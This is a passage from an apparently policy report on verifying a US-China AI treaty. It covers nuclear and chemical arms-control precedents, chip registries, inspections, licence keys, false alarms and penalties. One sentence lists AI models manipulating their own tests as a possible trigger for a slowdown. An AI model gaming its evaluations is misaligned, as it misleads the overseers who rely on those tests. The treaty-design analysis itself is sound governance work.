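The agency also has timeliness goals, which are to detect a diversion within one month, three months or a year, depending on how much work the material needs before it can be used in a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these periods rest on the cautious assumption that the state has already built and tested the rest of the weapon. An AI treaty could similarly assume that a violator has its data and code ready. A significant quantity of chips would then be the number that could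 finish a prohibited training run between two inspections. With monthly inspections, that is about 950 H100s for a cap of 10^24 FLOP and 950,000 for 10^27.

Inspectors don't have to remeasure a container if its seal is unbroken and the camera recording shows that nobody opened it. For other material, they measure many containers quickly to detect large thefts from a few, and measure a random sample precisely to detect small thefts spread across many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a detection rate of at least 90%. Its verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, enough to buy 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

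As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb pursued it outside the safeguards.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq let inspectors check its declared nuclear sites while it worked on a bomb in neighboring buildings. Other countries learned how close it had come to building one only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities that the original safeguards missed.

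The safeguards had this gap from the start. Historians suggest that the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, thought most countries couldn't build them, and doubted that states would accept inspectors with wide access. Iraq proved the first two assumptions wrong, and the shock made governments more willing to accept such inspectors.

The IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as wiping surfaces for particles of nuclear material. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must declare nuclear-related activities, including centrifuge manufacturing, and let inspectors visit almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors still need to know where to go, and Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable for this. When inspectors confirm a tip, the accusation becomes credible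 to countries that do not trust the agency that supplied it.

The protocol has a good record but has rarely been tested. Baker found only one state, Iran, that pursued nuclear weapons while applying it. Iran denies this, but inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, and Iran struggled to explain them. One detection in one attempt is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a detection rate as low as 5%. The agency is also slow to clear states of suspicion. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with protocols in force.

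North Korea's case shows that early detection may not be enough to stop a weapons program. The IAEA's first inspections in the country found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After years of diplomacy, North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### Counting missiles

SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles, had no inspections in 1972 because the Soviets feared espionage. Each side used its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. This was enough because missile silos and submarines are large and hard to hide. Wasil and colleagues suggest that similar promises would make satellite searches for data centres more effective.

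The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers, so the parties exchanged lists of where each missile was and sent inspectors to check. Teams of 30 monitors also lived beside a few of the other side's missile factories. They never went inside, but examined anything leaving that was big enough to contain a banned missile. START I extended inspections to long-range missiles in 1991, and New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

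Inspectors visited only declared sites and left the search for hidden missiles to satellites and spies. The detailed lists still made lying riskier. If Russia had reported only its national total, the United States would have needed to find most of the missiles to prove the total false. Because Russia reported the number at each base, a single visit could expose a false figure. A chip registry that records each chip's building and rack would have the same advantage over a national total.

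In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, but the United States did not withdraw from the treaty until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF case fits that complaint fairly well. A response that took five years would come too late to stop a nine-month training run.

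New START failed differently, because its inspections depended on both sides' continuing consent. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after 328 visits. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it promised to respect the limits. The United States could still count silos by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. In its report for 2024, the US State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed below the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads all year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Inspections at American and Chinese data centres would need the same consent, and an unrelated dispute could end them, as the war in Ukraine did under New START.

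### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their shape, but they could not confirm that the objects were real warheads. Inspectors would need to confirm this under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads. Radiation measurements could provide that confirmation, but they also reveal secrets about the warheads' design.

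An information barrier lets inspectors use the measurement without seeing it. The parties first agree on a few attributes, such as that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium has the isotope mix typical of weapons, and that its mass is above a certain threshold. They put the radiation detector and a simple computer inside a shielded case. The computer compares the readings with the agreed values, lights a green or red lamp, and erases the data.

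Both sides have to trust the case. The host worries that the case might store or transmit the readings, and the inspectors worry that a hidden switch might turn on the green lamp. One solution is to build several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle, so a host that had tampered with the copies would risk exposure. Any copy that has measured a real warhead stays with the host.

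The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on systems for verifying warheads from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No treaty has used such a system. This work is good evidence that rivals can design verification equipment together, but weak evidence that the equipment would withstand a determined cheat. The trusted clusters and sealed meters proposed for data centres apply the same principle to a harder problem, because the software that inspectors would have to judge may change every week, while a warhead's attributes stay the same for decades.

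### Chemical weapons and private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting private companies. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, plastics or medicines. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A plant must declare its work above a set quantity and is open to inspection above a higher one. For the least restricted list, these thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes a year. The licensing treaties for AI have a similar structure.

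The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out about 240 industry inspections a year before the pandemic. Roughly 5,000 plants were open to inspection, so the average plant could expect a visit about once every twenty years. Companies may protect trade secrets by negotiating what inspectors can see, an arrangement called managed access.

Any member may also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No state has made such a request. A government that accuses another and finds nothing loses credibility, may face a retaliatory request, and may reveal how its spies work. Without a test case, it is impossible to say how well challenge inspections would work.

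The OPCW has verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that its members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, but this does not show that they declared everything they had. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

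### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectorate. Members can consult each other about suspicions or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

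Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheating and expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Biology resembles AI in two ways that make verification difficult. The equipment has many innocent uses, and a pocket-sized sample can produce any amount of new material.

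### When inspection makes a state less safe

The American objection was an example of a wider problem that *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman ask why states build weapons when an agreement would save both sides money. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors. But inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help an enemy attack.

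Their model extends the earlier calculation about cheating. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that the rival detects it if it has not yet succeeded. The cheat gains G if it succeeds and pays k to try. If the rival discovers the effort, or success makes it obvious, the cheat forfeits S, its reward for complying. Leaving out the lower value of future payoffs, a state complies when:

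[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. The transparency requirement is the detection rate the rival needs, which is 22% if G is 40 and 89% if G is 100. The security requirement limits openness, because beyond some point the rival would learn so much that it would prefer to break the deal and use the information. If that limit corresponds to a detection rate of 50%, an agreement is possible when G is 40 but not when it is 100.

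It follows that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Information barriers and confidential checks are therefore valuable even to a government that completely distrusts its rival.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because countries could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to war, and only inspections could have revealed this. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

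Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

The INF negotiations had a better outcome. Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Its negotiators settled for less access and designed a sensor for the factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

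These cases support the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. For AI, the theory implies that how severe the trade-off is depends on what else a data centre contains. A commercial data centre in an open society contains valuable secrets, but few that would help an enemy win a war. A military data centre may contain targeting software or intelligence. Keeping military chips in separate buildings would make the commercial sites easier to inspect, but would also give a state an obvious place to cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information.

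Another option is to ban the civilian technology too. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have prohibited all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but would have sacrificed their civilian value. The hardwired pause would similarly ban chips that can train models, but would allow inference to reduce the loss.

### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker wrote his study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He expects three main objections to chip-based verification and argues that preparation could reduce each to a level states have accepted before.

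The first obstacle is secrecy, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and states have let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. The second is cost. Baker's rough calculations suggest that verification would cost no more than nuclear safeguards if a treaty covered only very large training runs in data centres. The third is a lack of legal powers and precedents. The IAEA began with research reactors, then covered all declared facilities and finally gained access to undeclared ones. Negotiators in the early years would have considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable breach of sovereignty.

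Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose powers are easy to expand. The IAEA's experience supports this, since the agency could adopt new technology by majority vote but needed each state to ratify wider access, which took years longer. He also recommends developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. His conclusion depends heavily on this research, much of which remains unfinished. He also compares AI with nuclear treaties that states did sign, and the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe explains why there are so few such treaties.

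### The regimes beside AI

| Regime | Result so far | AI counterpart | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards at declared sites | No known large diversion, but missed Iraq's secret work | Chip registry and monitored facilities | An owner can misuse a chip without moving it |
| Additional Protocol | Found traces of undeclared work in Iran | Visits to suspected hidden clusters | Computation leaves no particles |
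| SALT I | Satellites were sufficient without inspectors | Satellite search for large data centres | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| INF, START I and New START | Inspections worked while both sides allowed them | American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres | A training run has no visible flight test |
| Information barriers | Prototypes only | Trusted clusters and sealed meters | The software under inspection keeps changing |
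| Chemical Weapons Convention | Verified destruction of declared stocks, but not the absence of others | Inspection of commercial data centres | Chemical plants yield samples to test |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union violated it for years | A pledge without inspections | Training a frontier model needs far more equipment |

### Where the comparison fails

The workload of inspectors would depend more on the number of data centres than on the millions of AI chips inside them. The IAEA applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, close to the upper estimate of 1,325 for data centres above 10 megawatts. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, or 8 to 23 times as many as the IAEA's sites. A treaty with a high threshold could therefore cover about as many sites as the IAEA does, but the MIRI draft would cover far more because its threshold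 is lower. Inspecting privately owned sites also has precedents in the chemical industry and nuclear power.

Distinguishing lawful from prohibited use is harder. Instruments can distinguish uranium for a power station from uranium for a bomb, but a chip is physically the same whether it has served customers or trained a prohibited model. Harack and colleagues consider AI agreements about as verifiable as earlier agreements when they cover similar things, such as sharing a sensitive technology. They identify rules about computations as the fundamentally new difficulty.

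Chips also keep no trace of past violations that inspectors could collect by swabbing a wall. Particles found this way in Iran let the IAEA discover undeclared nuclear work after it had taken place. If the owner of a secret cluster deletes its records and starts serving customers, an inspector who arrives a month later may find nothing wrong. AI inspectors would need either a reliable record made during the training run or a witness to it.

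Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once, so stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the store. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory cannot reveal the theft. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could also watch the other side destroy its missiles, but no inspector can confirm that every copy of a model has been destroyed. Once a model is trained, verification therefore resembles the biological case more than the nuclear one, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the least encouraging precedent.

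The amount needed to pose a danger also falls much faster for compute than for nuclear material. Critics say the IAEA's significant quantity could be up to eight times too high. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a correct threshold becomes eight times too high in less than two years. Arms control has no experience of revising limits at that speed. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the model Additional Protocol, and at the same rate the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 700 in that time.

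The nuclear record may also make detection look easier than it would be for AI. Baker argues that few successful bomb programmes have stayed secret, because states want the deterrence and prestige that a known weapon brings. A secretly trained model, however, could be most useful while rivals did not know about it, for instance in designing better models or breaking into rivals' computers. An AI treaty could therefore fail for years without anyone outside the violating state knowing.

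### Where AI may be easier

Chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium. They are separate items with serial numbers, so a registry would avoid the measurement errors of a plutonium plant. Similar errors would arise when inspectors tried to account for what the chips computed, because the part of a site's work they could not confirm would resemble "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting.

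The supply of advanced AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear material. One company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, whereas uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread across many countries. Plutonium also remains usable for thousands of years, while a hidden stock of chips would soon wear out and be hard to replace if a treaty controlled new production.

Most importantly, chips are programmable, so a chip might log its own use or refuse to work without a licence, which uranium cannot do. Harack and colleagues reject the common view that digital verification is harder than physical verification, and point out that cryptography already supports checks across the internet. That precedent has limits, since a website has good reason to protect its keys, while a state that wanted to cheat would attack the chips in its own data centres. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory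 Board disagreed about whether such hardware could work between states. The most optimistic thought production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

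## How the tools would be written into a treaty and enforced

A chip registry or network tap can restrain AI development only if a treaty makes someone responsible for it. The treaty must say who installs the device, who may read it and what happens if a reading looks wrong, in terms precise enough for others to prove a breach. American officials who negotiate security agreements with companies over foreign investment are required by law to make the terms effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A clause saying that parties "should monitor large data centres" would fail that test. A better clause would say that each party "shall declare every cluster above the limit in Annex 1 within 120 days", which gives inspectors a number and a date to check.

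### Definitions, declarations and the registry

Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so the MIRI draft relies on a cluster's total capacity and leaves the exact definition of a chip to an annex. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100s, so it already includes the memory limit Rahman recommends. Servers count as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building are enough to form a cluster that the draft covers.

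The draft counts FLOP either as 16-bit equivalents or as the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 8-bit operations therefore counts as 10^24 FLOP, so a developer cannot reduce its total by switching to lower precision. The 2023 treaty's 32-bit definition did not prevent this.

Each state's opening declaration would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster, and how the chips are connected. Scher and colleagues also consider staggering the deadlines, with ten days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another thirty for those above 10,000. This would suit inspectors, who can find large sites first, but it would give the owners of small clusters longer to hide them.

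After that, states would update the register at least every 90 days. This is a long interval if the compute cap is low, since 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. The duty to report movements matters more. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission. If states followed this rule, the register would account for scrapped chips, which inspectors otherwise cannot tell from hidden ones.

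### Inspection rights, device standards and secrets

For routine inspections, the MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every covered cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, and it would forbid states from spreading their chips over more sites than inspectors can cover. For a challenge inspection, both the accuser and the host would have to approve the team. The host could use this power to stall, so the treaty's technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors. During the 24 hours before the host had to open the site, officials could watch it and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most twenty challenge inspections a year, which limits harassment.

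A clause on technical standards should specify what a device must achieve, not which product to use. For example, it might require a seal to show damage after a week of attack in a state laboratory, or a network recorder to miss no more than one message in a million. Engineers could then replace a compromised device without reopening negotiations.

The confidentiality clause in the MIRI draft has a gap. Inspectors could not remove storage devices or data from a training site, and the technical body would log who had seen what. But the body would also have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A South Korean company that submitted its training code for approval would apparently be showing it to two foreign governments, which could pass it to the company's competitors. A trusted cluster that released only a verdict would protect the company better,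 so smaller states would have good reason to insist on one.

### Who may change the numbers

Compute thresholds and device standards go out of date much faster than countries can negotiate and ratify a treaty. Each country ratifies through its own procedure, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The IAEA's statute took three years to negotiate and another year to come into force (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 81-fold in four years.

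The usual solution is to keep the purposes, rights and penalties in the main text and put the numbers in an annex that a technical body can revise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspection to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes technical changes easier to adopt than amendments. An AI treaty's annex could hold the training caps, the list of covered chips, the tests for devices and the share of work that inspectors re-run.

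The annex's usefulness depends on the voting rules for changing it. In the MIRI draft, an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country can keep an outdated cap in force by doing nothing. Simple majority voting could make changes too easy, because a bloc with enough allies could use the treaty body against its rival.

One possible compromise is a nine-member board, with three members nominated by each of the two powers and three acceptable to both. If a change needs six votes, neither power can pass or block it alone. It would also help to have a default, such as lowering the cap by a fixed factor each year unless six members vote to hold it, so that inaction tightens the treaty instead of weakening it. Both governments would probably want limits on the board, such as barring it from lowering a cap more than threefold in a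 year or changing the rules on penalties.

Under the MIRI draft, amendments to the main text take effect as soon as the United States and China agree to them. Other members may only make recommendations, so the two countries could change those members' duties without their consent.

### Legal limits on inspecting private data centres

A treaty binds states, but companies own most of the chips. The US Constitution protects business premises against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused them entry, but could get one by showing that the visit followed a neutral plan.

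Congress set rules for international inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. If a company refuses a routine inspection, officials must obtain an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. The Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If the same provisions applied to an AI treaty, they could block many of the inspections the treaty provided for. The evidence for a challenge inspection might come from a spy whom the government did not want to describe to a judge, and the 24-hour deadline leaves little time to argue.

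Congress could avoid most of these disputes by making consent to inspection a condition of owning a covered cluster. Some industries already have permanent inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless a government inspector is present. These inspectors are American officials, however, and a court might rule differently on a Chinese engineer inspecting a commercial data centre.

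If the US government switches off privately owned chips, it may have to compensate their owners, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use its power to take property to move chips into monitored sites. Buying 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Whether a temporary shutdown also counts as a taking would depend on its length and on the court.

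The legal basis for controls inside chips is less certain. Bernabei and colleagues point to a 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone, and no court settled whether the government could compel a company to help in this way. They advise regulators to collect as little information as possible, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and to leave the training data alone.

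China would have to adjust its laws too. Its 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and a cautious company might apply that rule to treaty inspectors.

### A phased agreement between two rivals

Two rival states could begin with intelligence and inspections, which are available now, and permit more as verification improves. Hardware controls would come last because they require new chips.

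Suppose both states decide that they can tolerate a hidden training run of up to 10^26 FLOP, but nothing larger. One H100 completes about 10^22 FLOP in 290 days. If inspectors can confirm a share c of the work done in one hall of a data centre, only the rest could be hidden training, so:

chips the hall may run = 10^26 ÷ [10^22 × (1 − c)]

| Phase | Main evidence | Work confirmed | Chips running in one hall | Development allowed |
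|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declarations, inspectors, cameras and seals | None | 10,000 | Existing services and training up to 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | Network recording and re-running of declared work | 90% | 100,000 | Larger services and licensed training up to 10^27 FLOP |
| 3 | Records and licences in new chips | 99% | 1,000,000 | Licensed training above 10^27 FLOP, if both states accept the risk |

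In the first phase, inspectors would count the chips and check that no fast cables connect one hall to another. They could not tell what the chips were computing, so they would assume the worst-case use and limit the hardware accordingly. A campus with 100,000 chips could keep all of them running if it divided them among ten isolated halls. Operators would have to switch off and seal any chips that they could not isolate or did not want foreigners near. Training up to 10^26 FLOP would be legal because inspectors could not detect it, and a stricter rule would restrain only the side that complied.

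The second phase begins when recorders and trusted clusters have passed a test in which both states tried to cheat. Inspectors can then account for most of the work, so a hall may hold enough chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP, which inspectors can follow from start to finish. In the third phase, chips with built-in controls replace old ones, which stay under the second phase's rules until they are taken out of service. By the estimates given earlier, this replacement could not be widespread before about 2032. If someone found a way to defeat a device, the halls that relied on it would return to the previous phase.

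The two states could also use better verification to tighten the treaty. If 99% of the work were confirmed, a state could hide only 10^24 FLOP in a hall of 10,000 chips.

The example is weak because it assumes that each hall is separate. Ten halls that secretly shared one training run could reach 10^27 FLOP in the first phase. Inspectors would also have to limit outside connections, and new methods of distributed training make such limits less reliable each year.

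Many analysts think even the first phase would come too soon. Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with joint declarations, followed by yearly confidential disclosures about the most powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* expects "red lines" and restrictions on releasing models only after a gradual process has restored some trust. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now and proposes that each country reduce the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. The two countries could still test inspection equipment together in the meantime.

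### Who holds the licence keys

The third phase depends on who can renew a chip's licence. If there are n key holders and a renewal needs k signatures, any n − k + 1 holders can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. If renewal needs three of five signatures, for example, three refusals are enough. If the United States and China held two of the five keys each, the fifth holder would decide every dispute between them, and if they held one each, the other three holders would decide.

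Finding those three would be difficult. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea know the chip industry well, but all are American allies. The United States and China are already highly suspicious of each other's software. According to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned staff from using the model. American officials have considered further security reviews of Chinese models.

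A more acceptable clause might let each government renew the licences of its own chips but require it to record every renewal in a log that the other government can read. Neither could switch off the other's data centres, but each would see if the other kept a chip running after declaring it lost, or renewed more licences than its declared chips needed. The log would not stop a government that chose to break the treaty openly, so the other side would still need its own way to respond.

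### Companies, small states and outsiders

Each member would have to pass laws that make its treaty commitments binding on companies. The United States did this for chemical weapons with the 1998 Act, and for ozone-depleting substances by amending the Clean Air Act. Cloud providers would be a natural place to start because they already record how many chips each customer uses, of what type and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such records as usable today. A customer could still split a large job among several providers, so the national authority would have to combine their reports. The paper also notes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own compute figures, without an independent technical check. A treaty would have to require such a check.

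A state with few chips would only have to declare them, control imports and allow occasional inspections. Its main concern is what it gets in return. Bernabei and colleagues note that a UN advisory body has called for "federated access" to compute, and that countries building an AI industry, such as Saudi Arabia and South Korea, may resist an American-led system that holds them back. A guaranteed share of time on monitored clusters would give them a benefit that inspections alone do not.

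Countries outside the treaty could still train any model they liked, and might attract companies that wanted the same freedom. But under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the members decided to cut off that access too. Losing this supply would hurt a country that imports its chips, and more each year as its old ones wore out, but it would matter much less to a country that could build its own.

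Financial regulation offers some evidence that countries may adapt to international rules without signing them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering. *Soft Law, Hard Consequences* (Bello, 2026) examines how the task force influences national laws even though its standards are not binding and are unevenly enforced. The task force also publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks more wary of them. Chipmakers and cloud companies might become similarly wary of countries outside an AI treaty.

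Taiwan needs a special arrangement, because it makes most advanced AI chips and China would not accept it signing the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice, in which Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Disputes and false alarms

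Most alarms would be false, even with good detectors. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites and one of them is cheating. Each month, the detector has a 90% chance of flagging the cheating site and a 1% chance of flagging any honest site. It will flag about eleven honest sites for every cheating one, so only about 8% of alarms are correct. If a second test is equally accurate and makes errors for different reasons, a site that both tests flag is cheating about 89% of the time.

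The first alarm should lead to more checks, such as re-running the declared work, and not to a public accusation. If a site failed a second test, inspectors would visit it, and the parties would consider penalties only after the inspectors had found physical evidence or a false record. A wrong accusation may expose an intelligence source, interrupt services that hospitals or banks rely on, and persuade an honest government that its rival is using the treaty to harass it.

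But careful procedure gives a violator more time. In the MIRI draft, the accused state has five days to explain itself, half the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation fails to satisfy the accuser and the Executive Council immediately orders an inspection, the host has another 24 hours to open the site. In those six days, 10,000 H100s could complete about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft's cap.

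A temporary shutdown would remove this advantage. The operator would switch off the suspected chips when the second test failed and keep them off until the dispute was over. To discourage careless accusations, the accuser could pay for the lost computing time if inspectors found nothing. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, six days without 10,000 chips would cost about $2.9 million. A government could easily afford that, so the payment would do more to compensate the owner than to deter a hostile accuser.

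### When cheating pays

In the simplest version, cheating pays only if:

expected gain > chance of detection × penalty

If a secret model is worth 100 to the state that trains it, and its rival has an 80% chance of detecting the violation, the penalty has to exceed 125 to deter the violation. This calculation is useful for comparing treaties quickly, but it treats early and late detection as equally good.

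Let G be the value of the finished model and L the penalty. Let e be the chance that others discover the training and stop it before it ends, and d the chance that they discover it at any time. A cheat gets the model only if nobody stops the run, so cheating pays when:

(1 − e) × G > d × L

If G is 100, L is 50 and d is 90%, the expected penalty is 45. When every detection comes after the run has finished, e is zero and the expected gain is 100, so the state benefits from cheating. When every detection comes in time, e is 90% and the expected gain falls to 10, which is less than the expected penalty. If detection always came too late, even inspectors who never missed a violation would fail to deter this state, because the model's value of 100 would still exceed the full penalty of 50.

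Late penalties may also be smaller in practice, because a state that already had a much more capable model could use it to defend itself against cyberattacks, or offer others access in return for dropping sanctions. Wasil and colleagues therefore define early detection as detection before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Under a treaty, then, detecting, judging and stopping a run has to take less time than the run itself.

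The penalties should also rise with the seriousness of the offence. If a late declaration carried the same penalty as a secret frontier training run, a government that had missed a deadline would risk little more by cheating outright. A reasonable scale might be extra inspections at the site, then closure of the site, then a halt on new chips for the whole country, and finally the release of the other parties from their own limits. The last step matters most between the United States and China, since each could take it without anyone's help, but it is the most dangerous because it restarts the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

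### Agreed triggers for a slowdown

All these responses require someone to prove that a rival broke a rule. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a way to slow development without accusing anybody. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries will not agree on a permanent limit on the pace of development but might agree in advance on when to slow down. They would choose early warning signs that capabilities were approaching danger faster than safeguards could keep up, and would slow or pause specified kinds of development when those signs appeared.

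The signs Wagman suggests include rapid growth in the research that AI systems do on their own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual increases in chip use. Inspectors could measure chip use with the tools described in this section. The other signs depend on information held inside companies, and two developers might measure the share of research done by AI very differently.

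Triggers avoid some of the harm of false accusations, since a pause would not imply that anyone had cheated, but they still need a clause specifying who must pause. If only the developer that reported a warning sign had to pause, every developer would have a reason not to look for one. Pausing all developers at once would remove much of that incentive, though a country that was behind might then exaggerate a warning to hold back the leader. Tests that both countries could repeat would make this harder. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, for compliance to be the rational choice, which is the condition in the inequality above.

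### Leaving the treaty

Arms control treaties normally let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the MIRI draft requires twelve months. The right notice period depends on how quickly the other parties could restart their own programmes. If they needed six months to reassemble teams and reconnect clusters, 90 days' notice would leave them three months behind.

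A notice period helps only if the limits still apply during it. In 90 days of unrestricted work, 100,000 H100s could complete about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The clause should therefore keep inspectors on site and seals in place until the last day, and let the other parties prepare to resume development as soon as they receive the notice. A state that removed the inspectors early would lose the benefit of surprise, because the others could treat the removal as a violation and respond at once.
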